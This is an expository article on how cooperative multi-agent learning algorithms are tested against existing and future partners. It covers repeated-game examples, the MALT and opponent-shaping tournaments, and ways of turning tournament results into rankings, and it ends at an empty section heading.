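# Testing cooperative learning algorithms against existing algorithms, and the problem of partners not yet invented

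## What it means for a learning algorithm to do well among others

Multi-agent learning is the study of programs that adapt their behaviour while the programs around them adapt too. It belongs partly to artificial intelligence and partly to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A cooperative learning algorithm is a program of this kind designed to reach outcomes that are good for both sides. Its designer usually writes only one of the sides. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) gives the examples of rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake site from different parts of the world and an e-commerce agent that has to work with older agents nobody can change any more. The designer can test the algorithm against existing programs, but it will also meet some that nobody has written yet.

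### Games, strategies and equilibria

A stage game is a single round in which two players each choose an action without seeing the other's choice, and a fixed table gives each player's payoff for that pair of actions. A player's partner is the other player, even if their interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

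| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever its partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this stage game. A player's maximin value is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. Here that value is 1, which a player can secure by defecting.

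The second game has no conflict. Two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each swerves to its own left or right. If they choose the same side, they pass and get 1 each; otherwise they collide and get 0.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both robots choosing left and both choosing right are equally good equilibria. There is also a worse equilibrium in which each robot tosses a coin. The maximin value is 1/2, because a coin toss matches any partner half the time and no other rule guarantees more.

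A repeated game consists of the same stage game, played many times with the same partner, where each player sees what the other did. A strategy for it is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history of play. Two actions per player make four outcomes per round, so after ten rounds there are already more than a million histories for a strategy to cover. A learning algorithm is a rule that chooses each action from the history and so can change its behaviour in response to its partner. Four very simple strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma serve as examples throughout the field:

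- Always cooperate and always defect ignore the history.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats the partner's previous action.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for ever.

Repetition makes cooperation possible between self-interested players. Suppose each round counts γ times as much as the round before it, with γ below 1. Against grim trigger, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defection brings 5 once and 1 thereafter, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 1/2 or more, and two grim-trigger players are then in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that the folk theorem, a family of results about the payoffs that equilibria of repeated games can sustain, generally allows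 a vast range of equilibria. A player must therefore still choose which equilibrium to play, and the partner may choose a different one.

### Why the best policy depends on the partner

A program that learns alone has a definite target. The usual model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action taken. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action, provably converges to the optimal values when the states and actions are finite and certain conditions hold. In the simplest case, with one state, trying a bad action lowers the reward for that round but doesn't change the rewards available in later rounds.

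That safety is lost when the partner remembers earlier rounds. The best reply to always cooperate is to defect in every round and earn 5 each time. The best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate in every round and earn 3 each time, at least when the match has no known last round. No strategy is a best reply to both, because the two partners behave identically until the player defects, and after that grim trigger never cooperates again. Against tit-for-tat, a player can test the partner with one defection, return to cooperation, and lose only one point, earning 5 and then 0 instead of 3 in each of the two rounds.

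Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, conclude that a multi-agent setting has no global optimum for a learner to find. For any one partner with a known strategy, there is still a best reply, or a reply as close to best as one likes. But the designer has no strategy that is a best reply to every partner the algorithm might face.

Because the partner remembers, a player's actions also shape what it later has to respond to. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) illustrate this in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* with a stage game in which the row player earns more from Down than from Up whatever the column player does. If row always plays Down, an attentive partner settles on Left, and row gets 2 a round. But if row persists with Up, the partner's best reply becomes Right, and row gets 3. Row has in effect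 taught the partner to play Right, and Shoham et al. conclude that learning and teaching cannot be separated in such games.

Fictitious play, one of the oldest learning algorithms, doesn't try to teach its partner. It counts how often the partner has chosen each action, assumes those frequencies will stay the same, and plays the best reply to them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to any frequencies is to defect, so fictitious play defects in every round against tit-for-tat. It averages about 1 point per round, although cooperation would have earned it 3.

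### Which question this is

Shoham, Powers and Grenager distinguished five aims in work on multi-agent learning. The computational aim is to use learning to calculate some property of a game, such as an equilibrium. The descriptive aim is to model accurately how people, animals or organisations learn. The normative aim is to find which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another. The remaining two aims are prescriptive, meaning they concern how a program ought to learn. In the cooperative version, one designer sets the rules for every program and wants the whole team to do well. In the non-cooperative version, the designer controls a single program and wants it to earn a high reward among whatever others are present.

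Testing a cooperative algorithm against other people's algorithms falls under the non-cooperative prescriptive aim. "Non-cooperative" here means that the players are controlled separately, so nobody can oblige the partner to run the recommended program. Shoham and colleagues define an effective strategy under this aim as one that earns a high reward in its environment, and the main feature of the environment is the class of possible opponents. They add that a researcher should have reasons for the class chosen, a requirement that accounts for much of the subject's difficulty.

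The normative aim remains, though. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) argued that, outside cooperative systems, there is no reason to expect different designers to use the same learning algorithm, and that choosing one is a move in a game against the other designers. If so, the algorithms designers choose now may affect which partners exist later.

Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, replied to the list that only some of its categories matter for economics. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected from an AI perspective that game theory cannot usefully frame all of multi-agent learning. Stone's objection is strong for problems such as robot football, where nobody can write down the payoff table. But for repeated games with a known table, it seems hard to do without the distinction between controlling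 every program and controlling one.

### Self-play and cross-play

Shoham and colleagues also noticed that most published results concerned self-play, a match between copies of one algorithm. (The word also names a training method in which copies improve by playing each other.) A match between algorithms that different people made, or that were trained separately, is called cross-play. Good results in self-play are a poor guide to results in cross-play, as the corridor game shows. A robot that always swerves left passes its own copy every time and earns 1, and so does a robot that always swerves right. When these two robots meet each other, they collide in every round and average 0.

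Learning may not repair this. Suppose two algorithms both copy the partner's previous move, but one starts with left and the other with right. Each always succeeds against a copy of itself, and each would come to match a partner that stayed on one side. When paired with each other, they both switch sides after every collision and never pass. It would help if one of them chose at random until its first success and then repeated that action, but designers who tested only in self-play would have had no reason to add this.

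Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, apply the swerving example to trained robots. Separate training runs settle on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found the same kind of failure in an experiment in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed entirely to coordinate with separately trained agents of the same kind. The nine better levers differ only by habit, so a player who picks one of them can expect to score about 0.11 with a stranger who does the same. Two strangers who reason alike would sensibly choose the 0.9 lever, which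 self-play training avoids.

A shared habit of this sort is a convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. The paper's method finds conventions using a cross-play matrix, which has a row and a column for each agent and shows the return of each pairing. Self-play results lie on the diagonal. High returns there and low returns elsewhere indicate that the agents have incompatible conventions.

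The gap between self-play and cross-play is not inevitable. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that cross-play success closely matched self-play success when five independently trained driving agents were tested in all pairings. Perhaps roads leave less room for arbitrary habits than a choice among ten identical levers does. The five agents were also trained with the same method, so they are a milder test than partners that another team trained with a different one.

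### Payoffs against a mixture

The set of algorithms that serve as partners in a test is the pool. A mixture, written μ, attaches a weight to each member of the pool, which one reads as the chance of meeting that member; the weights sum to 1. V(A, B) stands for A's average payoff per round against partner B, and V(A, μ) for the weighted average over the mixture:

V(A, μ) = Σ μ(B) · V(A, B), summed over every B in the pool.

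*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) defines the average for endless games as a lower limit, because the running average of some pairs of strategies never converges. The running averages of the four simple strategies do converge. Their long-run values in the Prisoner's Dilemma are as follows, with equal weights of 1/4 in the last column.

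| A | vs always cooperate | vs always defect | vs tit-for-tat | vs grim trigger | V(A, μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

Equal weighting is one choice among several ways of weighting and ranking, but some mixture is always present, even if nobody states it. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, accordingly use "environment" to mean a game together with a distribution over opponents. Stone and colleagues built the same idea into a procedure for teams. The tester draws a competent team from a pool, removes one member at random, tries each of two candidates in the vacant place, and adds up each candidate's scores over many draws. The candidates may know the pool in advance, but not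 which teammates they will get in a given draw.

### What "cooperative" adds

V(A, μ) counts only A's own payoff. If the partner always cooperates, a designer who considered only V would prefer an algorithm that always defects, earning 5 and leaving the partner 0. Ignoring the partner's payoff makes no difference in the corridor game, because the two payoffs are identical, but it matters in what Du and colleagues call mixed-motive settings, where each side has its own reward and their interests partly conflict.

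One remedy is to score the partner's payoff, V(B, A), as well. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) measure success by the partner's payoff alone. Their benchmark is the partner's payoff in the worst equilibrium for the partner, among the stage-game equilibria that no other equilibrium beats for both players. They expect outcomes that serve the partner well to serve the algorithm well too, which is plausible in many practical tasks but can fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The only equilibrium there is mutual defection, so two algorithms that always defect already meet the benchmark of 1. An algorithm that always cooperates earns nothing against one that always defects, yet gives that partner 5.

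A learning algorithm must therefore also resist exploitation. Du and colleagues describe the goal as reciprocal cooperation with like-minded partners, combined with robustness against those who try to take advantage. The maximin value is a natural floor, and Powers and Shoham require an algorithm's average payoff to come close to it or exceed it against any opponent. Tit-for-tat meets this requirement in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Over 100 rounds against always defect, it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of 0.99, just below the maximin value of 1. Always cooperate fails because it gets 0 in every round. Above that floor, the designer decides how much of the algorithm's own payoff to give up for the partner's sake. That decision may also affect people outside the match. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that society generally wants firms to compete on price, so cooperation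 between their pricing algorithms would be collusion.

### Partners outside the test

Suppose that after deployment a share 1 − ε of an algorithm's matches are with the published pool, weighted as in the test, and a share ε are with other algorithms, whose mixture is ν. Writing μ′ for the whole deployment mixture,

V(A, μ′) = (1 − ε) · V(A, μ) + ε · V(A, ν).

A tournament can measure V(A, μ), but we can't infer anything about V(A, ν) from the results unless something connects the new algorithms to the old ones or limits what the new ones can do to A.

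Even a small ε can matter. Suppose one newcomer makes up a fifth of all matches. It defects in the first round and cooperates in the second, then cooperates for ever if its partner cooperated in the second round and defects for ever if not. Always cooperate keeps cooperating after the opening defection and earns 3 a round in the long run, while tit-for-tat retaliates in the second round and ends up earning 1. If the four simple strategies share the other four-fifths of matches equally, always cooperate now averages 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.4, and tit-for-tat 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. Their order in the table has reversed, and no one analysing the original results would have predicted this.

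Tit-for-tat, however, cannot do worse than this. Whenever it cooperates with a defector and gets 0, it defects from the next round until the partner cooperates, and it scores 5 in that round. Its long-run average is therefore at least 1 against any partner, and its score in this example is at least 2.2 whatever the newcomers are. This bound comes from a proof about the strategy, and a tournament could not have established it. The designer has to establish as much as possible about V(A, μ′) from measurements of V(A, μ) and from such proofs, when ν consists of algorithms that nobody can yet run.

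## How a tournament among published algorithms is run

To measure V(A, μ), a researcher must have the algorithms play each other, and most of the work comes before the first match. Zawadzki and colleagues described that work in unusual detail. In 2008 they presented MALT (MultiAgent Learning Testbed), a program for running such tournaments, and used it to play eleven algorithms against one another in 600 games. They knew of no earlier experiment as large. Most of the papers they surveyed reported tests of a new algorithm against one or two others, and a 2006 paper reported a single run of a single game. The most varied earlier test, by Powers and Shoham, had eleven entrants, four of which were simple strategies that never adapt.

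### Choosing the algorithms and the games

The organizers first decide which algorithms may enter. Zawadzki and colleagues admitted only those that can play any two-player repeated game, which excluded algorithms written for two-action games or for games of pure conflict.

| Entrants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Plays the best reply to the partner's past action frequencies |
| Determined | Finds the stage-game equilibrium that pays it most and plays its own part for ever |
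| AWESOME, Meta | Switch between simpler strategies according to how the partner seems to be playing |
| GIGA-WoLF, GSA, RVσ(t) | Shift probability step by step towards actions that pay more |
| Q-learning | Keeps a running estimate of each action's value and takes no account of the partner |
| Minimax-Q, Minimax-Q-IDR | Learn the payoffs and play the strategy with the best worst case; the second first removes actions that are never worth playing |
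| Random | Gives every action the same probability |

Some of these algorithms need both players' payoffs to compute an equilibrium, while Q-learning needs only its own rewards. The testers gave each algorithm the information it needed, so the results may not apply to a program without access to its partner's payoffs.

Zawadzki and colleagues note that the algorithms in their pool have no mechanism for punishing a partner, so the pool contains nothing like tit-for-tat or grim trigger. An entrant could therefore exploit its partners with little risk of later retaliation.

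The games came from GAMUT, a public collection of generators, each of which produces random games of one type, such as price competition between two firms. Twelve generators supplied 500 games, 100 at each of five sizes from two actions per player to ten. A thirteenth, which covers every strategically distinct game with two actions each, supplied another 100. These choices create a second mixture, over games, in which the thirteenth generator accounts for a sixth of the matches and each of the others for about 7 per cent. Someone who expected to meet mostly price competition would want different weights. The testers rescaled all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.

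### Rebuilding the entrants and setting their parameters

Published algorithms rarely come as programs that can play each other, so the tester usually has to rewrite them from their descriptions. The new version may behave differently from the original, as happened with AWESOME. The original code was in C and MALT runs in Java, so Zawadzki and colleagues wrote a new version and compared the two in ten games, with 100 runs against the random entrant. The rewards differed significantly in three games, and the new version did better across the whole range of results in each. If the two versions had been equivalent, three or more such differences would have occurred by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The testers spent a long time checking their code against the published pseudo-code but never found the cause.

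Testers sometimes have to make a choice that an algorithm's published description leaves open. When AWESOME plays a copy of itself, both settle on one "special" equilibrium, but the original paper didn't specify which to use in a game that has several. The MALT version uses the first one that a standard solver finds, even if another would give both players higher payoffs. For Meta, the pseudo-code and the original program measured the difference between two patterns of play in different ways, and the testers followed the pseudo-code.

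Parameters cause similar trouble, because a low score in such a test may reflect the settings more than the algorithm. The testers mostly used published values, but after RVσ(t) performed very badly with them in early trials, they set more aggressive ones by hand. They kept the published step sizes for GIGA-WoLF, a close relative, although its designer had chosen them to draw smooth graphs and had run it for ten times as many rounds. Q-learning has only three parameters, all easy to set, which Zawadzki and colleagues suggest may partly explain its success.

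### Playing the matches and estimating the error

Most of the games are not symmetric, so each algorithm has to play each partner in both roles. Eleven algorithms make 121 ordered pairs, including eleven in which an algorithm plays a copy of itself. Each pair played 600 games, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds. The testers discarded the first 90,000 as a settling-in period and averaged the payoffs over the last 10,000.

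Discarding the early rounds gives the learners time to finish experimenting, but it also excludes any losses from that period from their scores. Meta's parameters include an exploration and coordination period of 90,000 rounds, exactly the rounds that the testers discarded. In a match of 1,000 rounds, Meta would never get past this period. The rankings therefore measure how well the algorithms do late in long matches, and a designer whose program will have short interactions needs a test that counts every round.

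The experiment ran each match only once and took about four months of processor time. The study's appendix proves that, for a given total number of runs, running each game once gives the most precise estimate of an average. If results vary between games with variance σ_g² and between runs of the same game with variance σ_w², the mean of n runs, with r runs of each game, has variance (r·σ_g² + σ_w²)/n, which is smallest when r is 1. But a single run reveals little about any particular match. If two randomising learners may end up earning either 1 each or 0 each in the same game, one run records only one of those outcomes.

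To estimate the error in the averages, the testers used bootstrapping, which imitates repeating the experiment by resampling the results already collected. They drew 6,600 results at random, with replacement, from each algorithm's 13,200, took the mean, and did this 2,500 times. They counted two algorithms as different if the ranges holding the middle 95 per cent of their means did not overlap. These ranges reflect chance in the draw of games and in the algorithms' random moves, but not the choice of partners, because every resample uses results from games with the same eleven algorithms.

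### What the tournament found

Q-learning had the highest mean reward, 0.714. RVσ(t), with its hand-picked parameters, scored 0.710, which was not significantly different. Both scored significantly higher than the other nine, and the random entrant scored 0.480. Q-learning was the best algorithm, or not significantly worse than the best, on ten of the thirteen generators. It also scored higher in self-play than any other entrant did, whereas most of the others scored lower in self-play than against other opponents.

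This surprised the testers, who had expected algorithms designed for multi-agent play to beat one designed for a single learner. The pool of entrants probably helped Q-learning, because most matches had settled into a fixed pattern by the recorded rounds. Even GIGA-WoLF, the entrant least likely to settle, did so in 87.0 per cent of its runs. Against a partner that has stopped changing and doesn't punish, one action is a best reply in every round, and Q-learning is a method for finding it. Partners that remembered a defection would have been a harder test.

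Zawadzki and colleagues also treated the choice of algorithm as a game between two designers, with the mean rewards as payoffs. In 90.2 per cent of the resampled versions of this game, it was an equilibrium for both designers to choose Q-learning, provided they could switch only to one of the other ten entrants.

Theorists had usually proved results about regret or equilibrium, and the tournament made it possible to check whether these go with high reward. External regret is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the best single action, assuming the partner's moves had stayed the same. For example, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 3 a round. Since tit-for-tat cooperated every time, constant defection would have earned 5 a round under this assumption, so the regret is 2. In reality, tit-for-tat would have defected in return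 from the second round on, and constant defection would have earned about 1 a round.

For every algorithm in the tournament, low regret went with high reward overall. Q-learning had the lowest average regret, 0.008 per round, although, unlike GIGA-WoLF and RVσ(t), it has not been proven to have regret that tends to zero. In the Traveller's Dilemma, however, high regret went with high reward for every algorithm except the one named determined. In this game, two players each name a price and each gains by slightly undercutting the other, but repeated undercutting leaves both with little. RVσ(t) and GSA also earned more in their runs with positive regret than in the rest. So a designer who wants cooperation should not use low regret as a substitute for reward.

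Algorithms also tended to earn more when their play ended closer to a stage-game equilibrium, again with the Traveller's Dilemma as the clearest exception. AWESOME reached an equilibrium in 54.3 per cent of its runs, more than any other entrant, and nearly always did so against its own copy. Yet it earned less in self-play than against other partners. The copies managed to agree on an equilibrium, but the one that the solver listed first was often poor. Agreement was also easier for algorithms of this sort because 58.5 per cent of the games had only one equilibrium.

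Minimax-Q, a worst-case strategy, is designed to secure its maximin value, but it fell short of that value in 28.9 per cent of its runs, compared with 1.8 per cent for Q-learning. It has to learn the payoffs before it can compute a safe strategy, and Zawadzki and colleagues suspect that its cautious play led to poor payoff estimates.

### Learners in mixed teams

The MALT study judged each algorithm by its own reward. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, also measured what the team as a whole received. They took five learners whose designers had mainly tested them among copies of themselves, and combined them in teams where every member kept adapting:

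- Joint action learning (JAL) estimates how often each partner chooses each action.
- Conditional joint action learning (CJAL) makes a separate estimate for each of its own actions.
- WoLF-PHC adjusts its action probabilities and learns faster when it seems to be losing.
- Regret matching favours the actions it regrets not having played.
- Nash-Q learns everyone's payoffs and plays its part of an equilibrium.

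The experimenters used games in which each player ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best without ties. Only 78 such games for two players with two actions each differ by more than relabelling, so the experimenters could test the algorithms on all of them instead of drawing a sample. In 21 of the 78, both players rank the same outcome first. Each two-player match lasted 100,000 rounds, and only the final fifth counted. A further test used 500 random three-player games and a variant of Stone and colleagues' team procedure, in which each of the five algorithms in turn joined two random teammates.

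The researchers recorded each algorithm's own payoff, the sum of the players' payoffs as a measure of welfare, and the product as a measure of fairness. Payoffs of 4 and 1 have the same sum as payoffs of 3 and 2, but a product of 4 instead of 6. The researchers also counted how often play settled, how often it ended in an equilibrium, and how often the outcome was Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would give one player more without giving another less.

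In the 57 games of conflict, the algorithms' own payoffs ranged only from 3.01 to 3.04 out of 4, with no significant differences. The algorithms did differ on the other criteria. CJAL reached Pareto-optimal outcomes most often, in 80.5 per cent of matches, and equilibria least often, in 84.7 per cent. WoLF-PHC reached the most equilibria (90.5 per cent) and the fewest Pareto-optimal outcomes (76.4 per cent). These two criteria can conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only stage-game equilibrium, mutual defection, is also the only outcome in pure actions that isn't Pareto-optimal. In the three-player games, teams containing CJAL had significantly higher welfare, though CJAL's own payoff was no better than the other algorithms'.

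Albrecht and Ramamoorthy concluded that there was no clear winner and that the choice depends on what the team values. For a designer who cares about the partner's payoff, CJAL looks the best of the five. However, the payoffs in their study are ranks, which treat small and large losses alike, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two algorithms are equally good. They gave most of the entrants the same learning and exploration rates. They accepted that the values were probably not the best but argued that tuning would make no fundamental difference in the long run. The trouble with RVσ(t) in the MALT study, where matches were equally long, makes this doubtful.

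### Partner pools in recent work

The entrants in both studies date from 2007 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date. A later comparison by the computer scientist Jacob Crandall and colleagues covered 25 algorithms. Much of the newer work on cooperative learners concerns opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the partner learns. The first such method, LOLA (2018), assumes that the partner is a naive learner, one that adjusts its policy to raise its own reward as if everyone else's behaviour were fixed. LOLA predicts the partner's next adjustment and takes it into account.

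*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler method. An action's advantage is how much better it is in the long run than the agent's average choice in that situation. Advantage Alignment makes actions that benefit the partner more likely when the agent's own past advantages add up to a positive number, and less likely when the sum is negative. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this produced behaviour close to tit-for-tat.

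Duque and colleagues froze the trained policy and matched it with a set of other policies without further training. One of their games was the Coin Game, in which two agents on a small grid collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes the other agent lose 3. The partners included a copy of the agent, a policy that always cooperates and a policy that always defects. The agent cooperated with the first two and avoided exploitation by the third. A frozen policy can still react to what happens within a match, so the test gives useful evidence about the policy that training produces. It doesn't show what two different algorithms do when both go on learning, as they did in the two older studies.

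Later papers apply Advantage Alignment to larger problems. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary multi-agent training drove language models towards greedy play in social dilemmas, and uses Advantage Alignment to train models that cooperate and resist exploitation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) compares Advantage Alignment with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a simulation of investment under climate risk. The Advantage Alignment agents learned to share the cost of reducing the risk, while the PPO agents failed to coordinate. The paper attributes part of this success to a strong initial bias towards cooperation, which appears when advantages are estimated with a common technique. An implementation that uses a different technique might be less cooperative.

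Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament closer to the MALT design in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their own entrant, DUOS, uses a neural network trained on many simulated partnerships to decide how the agent changes its policy after each match. They played it against other shaping methods and a naive learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and three other games. In all but the Coin Game, each pairing played 128 series of 50 matches of 20 rounds each, and the learners kept what they had learned from one match to the next. Every round counted, including the early ones. The table gives the row player's average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, for five of the nine entrants. The last column averages over all eight partners, including the four the table omits.

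| | M-FOS | SHAPER | LOLA-OM | Naive learner | DUOS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | – | 1.42 | 1.66 | 3.88 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| SHAPER | 1.35 | – | 1.92 | 3.53 | 2.13 | 1.94 |
| LOLA-OM | 1.53 | 1.77 | – | 2.90 | 2.76 | 1.96 |
| Naive learner | 1.08 | 1.57 | 2.60 | – | 0.90 | 1.64 |
| DUOS | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.58 | 3.96 | 2.93 | 2.18 |

DUOS came first and earned 2.93 a round with its own copies, close to full cooperation, but different methods rarely cooperated with each other. Only three of the 36 pairings of different entrants gave both sides more than 2 a round, and all three included LOLA-OM, a version of LOLA that models its partner from observed actions. M-FOS and SHAPER, which train against naive learners, did well against the naive learner but badly against each other. Part of DUOS's lead came from exploiting the naive learner, against which it earned 3.96 a round while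 the naive learner earned 0.90. Without that partner, DUOS's lead over LOLA-OM falls from 0.22 to 0.10.

DUOS again had the highest combined score over all five games, though it came third in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, and fifth in Stag Hunt, where the best outcome requires both players to take a risk. It had been first in Chicken until SHAPER was added. Zawadzki and colleagues had complained in 2008 that most experiments served to advocate a new algorithm, and this tournament is open to the same complaint because DUOS's designers ran it. But they took more care with rival algorithms than was usual in the earlier papers. Before admitting an algorithm, they tried where possible to reproduce a result from its own paper, and they nearly always decided beforehand what would count as success.

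Those checks show that rebuilding algorithms is still a serious problem. Lee and colleagues found no released code for the Advantage Alignment experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they rebuilt the method and trained it six times from different random starts. None of the runs reproduced the published result. For LOQA, the predecessor of Advantage Alignment, they succeeded in one of three attempts with the paper's settings and in none of three with the released code's settings, and they excluded both methods. A third method, Reciprocator, failed all eight attempts with the formula in its paper but passed all eight with its authors' code. These failures don't prove that the excluded methods don't work, but the exclusions left the tournament without Advantage Alignment, whose tit-for-tat-like behaviour would have made it an informative partner.

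The remaining entrants did not compete on equal terms. DUOS received only its own payoffs and the moves in its matches. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS and the naive learner also received the partner's current policy after every match. Reciprocator received this too, along with 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update. After deployment, an algorithm will not usually have access to a stranger's policy or to practice matches, so the scores of these three entrants may overstate how well they would do.

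## Turning tournament results into a score

A tournament produces a table of V(A, B), with a row for each algorithm and a column for each partner. To rank the algorithms, the tester has to reduce each row to one number, and which algorithm wins can depend on the method used. For example, suppose three strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma play ten-round matches. Each cell gives the row player's total, which is ten times V(A, B).

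| | vs tit-for-tat | vs always defect | vs always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |

For example, the always-defect strategy earns 5 points against tit-for-tat in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

### Averages, worst cases and best replies

If the designer knows how often the algorithm will meet each partner, the weighted average V(A, μ) is the natural score. Suppose 20 per cent of partners play tit-for-tat, 20 per cent always defect and 60 per cent always cooperate. Tit-for-tat then scores 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.6 × 30 = 25.8, always defect scores 34.8 and always cooperate scores 24. If the proportions are instead 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the scores are 23.7, 16.4 and 21. Always defect falls from first place to last, although the table has not changed.

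Testers who don't know the weights usually take the plain average, which treats every entrant as an equally likely partner. Always defect has the highest average, 24.7, compared with 23 for tit-for-tat and 20 for always cooperate. But if someone enters a second copy of tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat leads with 24.75 and always defect comes last with 22.

The worst-case score is the lowest entry in the row, min V(A, B) over every B in the pool. Always defect wins again with a score of 10, while the other two strategies score 9 and 0. This score suits a designer who expects an enemy to choose the partner. The 30 points that tit-for-tat earns with each of the other two partners don't affect its score.

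A tester can instead compare each result with the best that any entrant achieved against the same partner. Always defect looks safer if the tester subtracts, because its largest shortfall is 16 points (against tit-for-tat), while tit-for-tat's is 20 (against always cooperate). Tit-for-tat looks safer if the tester divides, because it never falls below 60 per cent of the best result, while always defect falls to 47 per cent.

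Another measure is the share of partners against whom an algorithm earns at least as much as any other entrant. Always defect is best against two of the three partners, and the other two strategies tie for best against tit-for-tat. This measure is useful to someone who will learn the partner's identity before choosing an algorithm. But it ignores margins, so always defect's one-point lead over tit-for-tat when the partner is a defector counts as much as its 16-point deficit when the partner is tit-for-tat.

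### Letting the mixture change

All these scores hold the mixture fixed. Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, lets each algorithm's share grow in proportion to its payoff, as it might if users gradually switched to whatever earned more:

next μ(A) = μ(A) · V(A, μ) / V̄, where V̄ is the average of V(A, μ) over the whole mixture.

Starting from 20/20/60, V̄ is 26.52 in ten-round totals. Tit-for-tat's share becomes 0.2 × 25.8 / 26.52, about 19 per cent, while always defect rises to 26 per cent and always cooperate falls to 54. Always defect keeps growing while it has cooperators to exploit, and peaks at about 78 per cent in the ninth generation, when few cooperators remain. If there were none, tit-for-tat with a share x would earn 9 + 21x and always defect would earn 10 + 4x, so tit-for-tat would be ahead once x exceeded 1/17. Its share is far above that, and by the twentieth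 generation it makes up about 97 per cent of the population.

The winner thus depends on when the tester stops and on the starting shares. If 5 per cent of the population played tit-for-tat and the rest always defected, always defect would take over. An algorithm whose share starts at zero stays at zero, so the dynamics don't test strategies outside the pool.

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, proposed a different evolutionary score. In their model everyone in a population of m individuals uses the same algorithm until a rare mutant appears with another. Individuals tend to copy whoever earns more, and the mutant's algorithm either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next mutation. If the mutant earns Δ more than the residents, it takes over with probability

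(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

or 1/m if Δ is zero. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. These probabilities describe a population that moves at random from one algorithm to another for ever, and an algorithm's score is the share of time the population spends using it.

In the single-population version, for games where both players have the same options, Δ compares what the mutant and a resident get when they play each other. When tit-for-tat plays always defect, tit-for-tat gets 9 and always defect gets 14. With 50 individuals and α = 0.1, a lone defector takes over a tit-for-tat population with probability 0.39, while a lone tit-for-tat player has less than one chance in a hundred billion of taking over a population of defectors. Always defect therefore gets almost the whole score. Δ leaves out the 30 points that tit-for-tat players get from each other, which were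 the reason tit-for-tat recovered under replicator dynamics.

α-Rank also has a version with a separate population for each player, in which those 30 points do count. When selection is strong, this version still ends in mutual defection here. Always cooperate does as well as tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat, so it can replace it by chance in one population, and defectors can then invade the other.

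### Duplicate entries and missing ones

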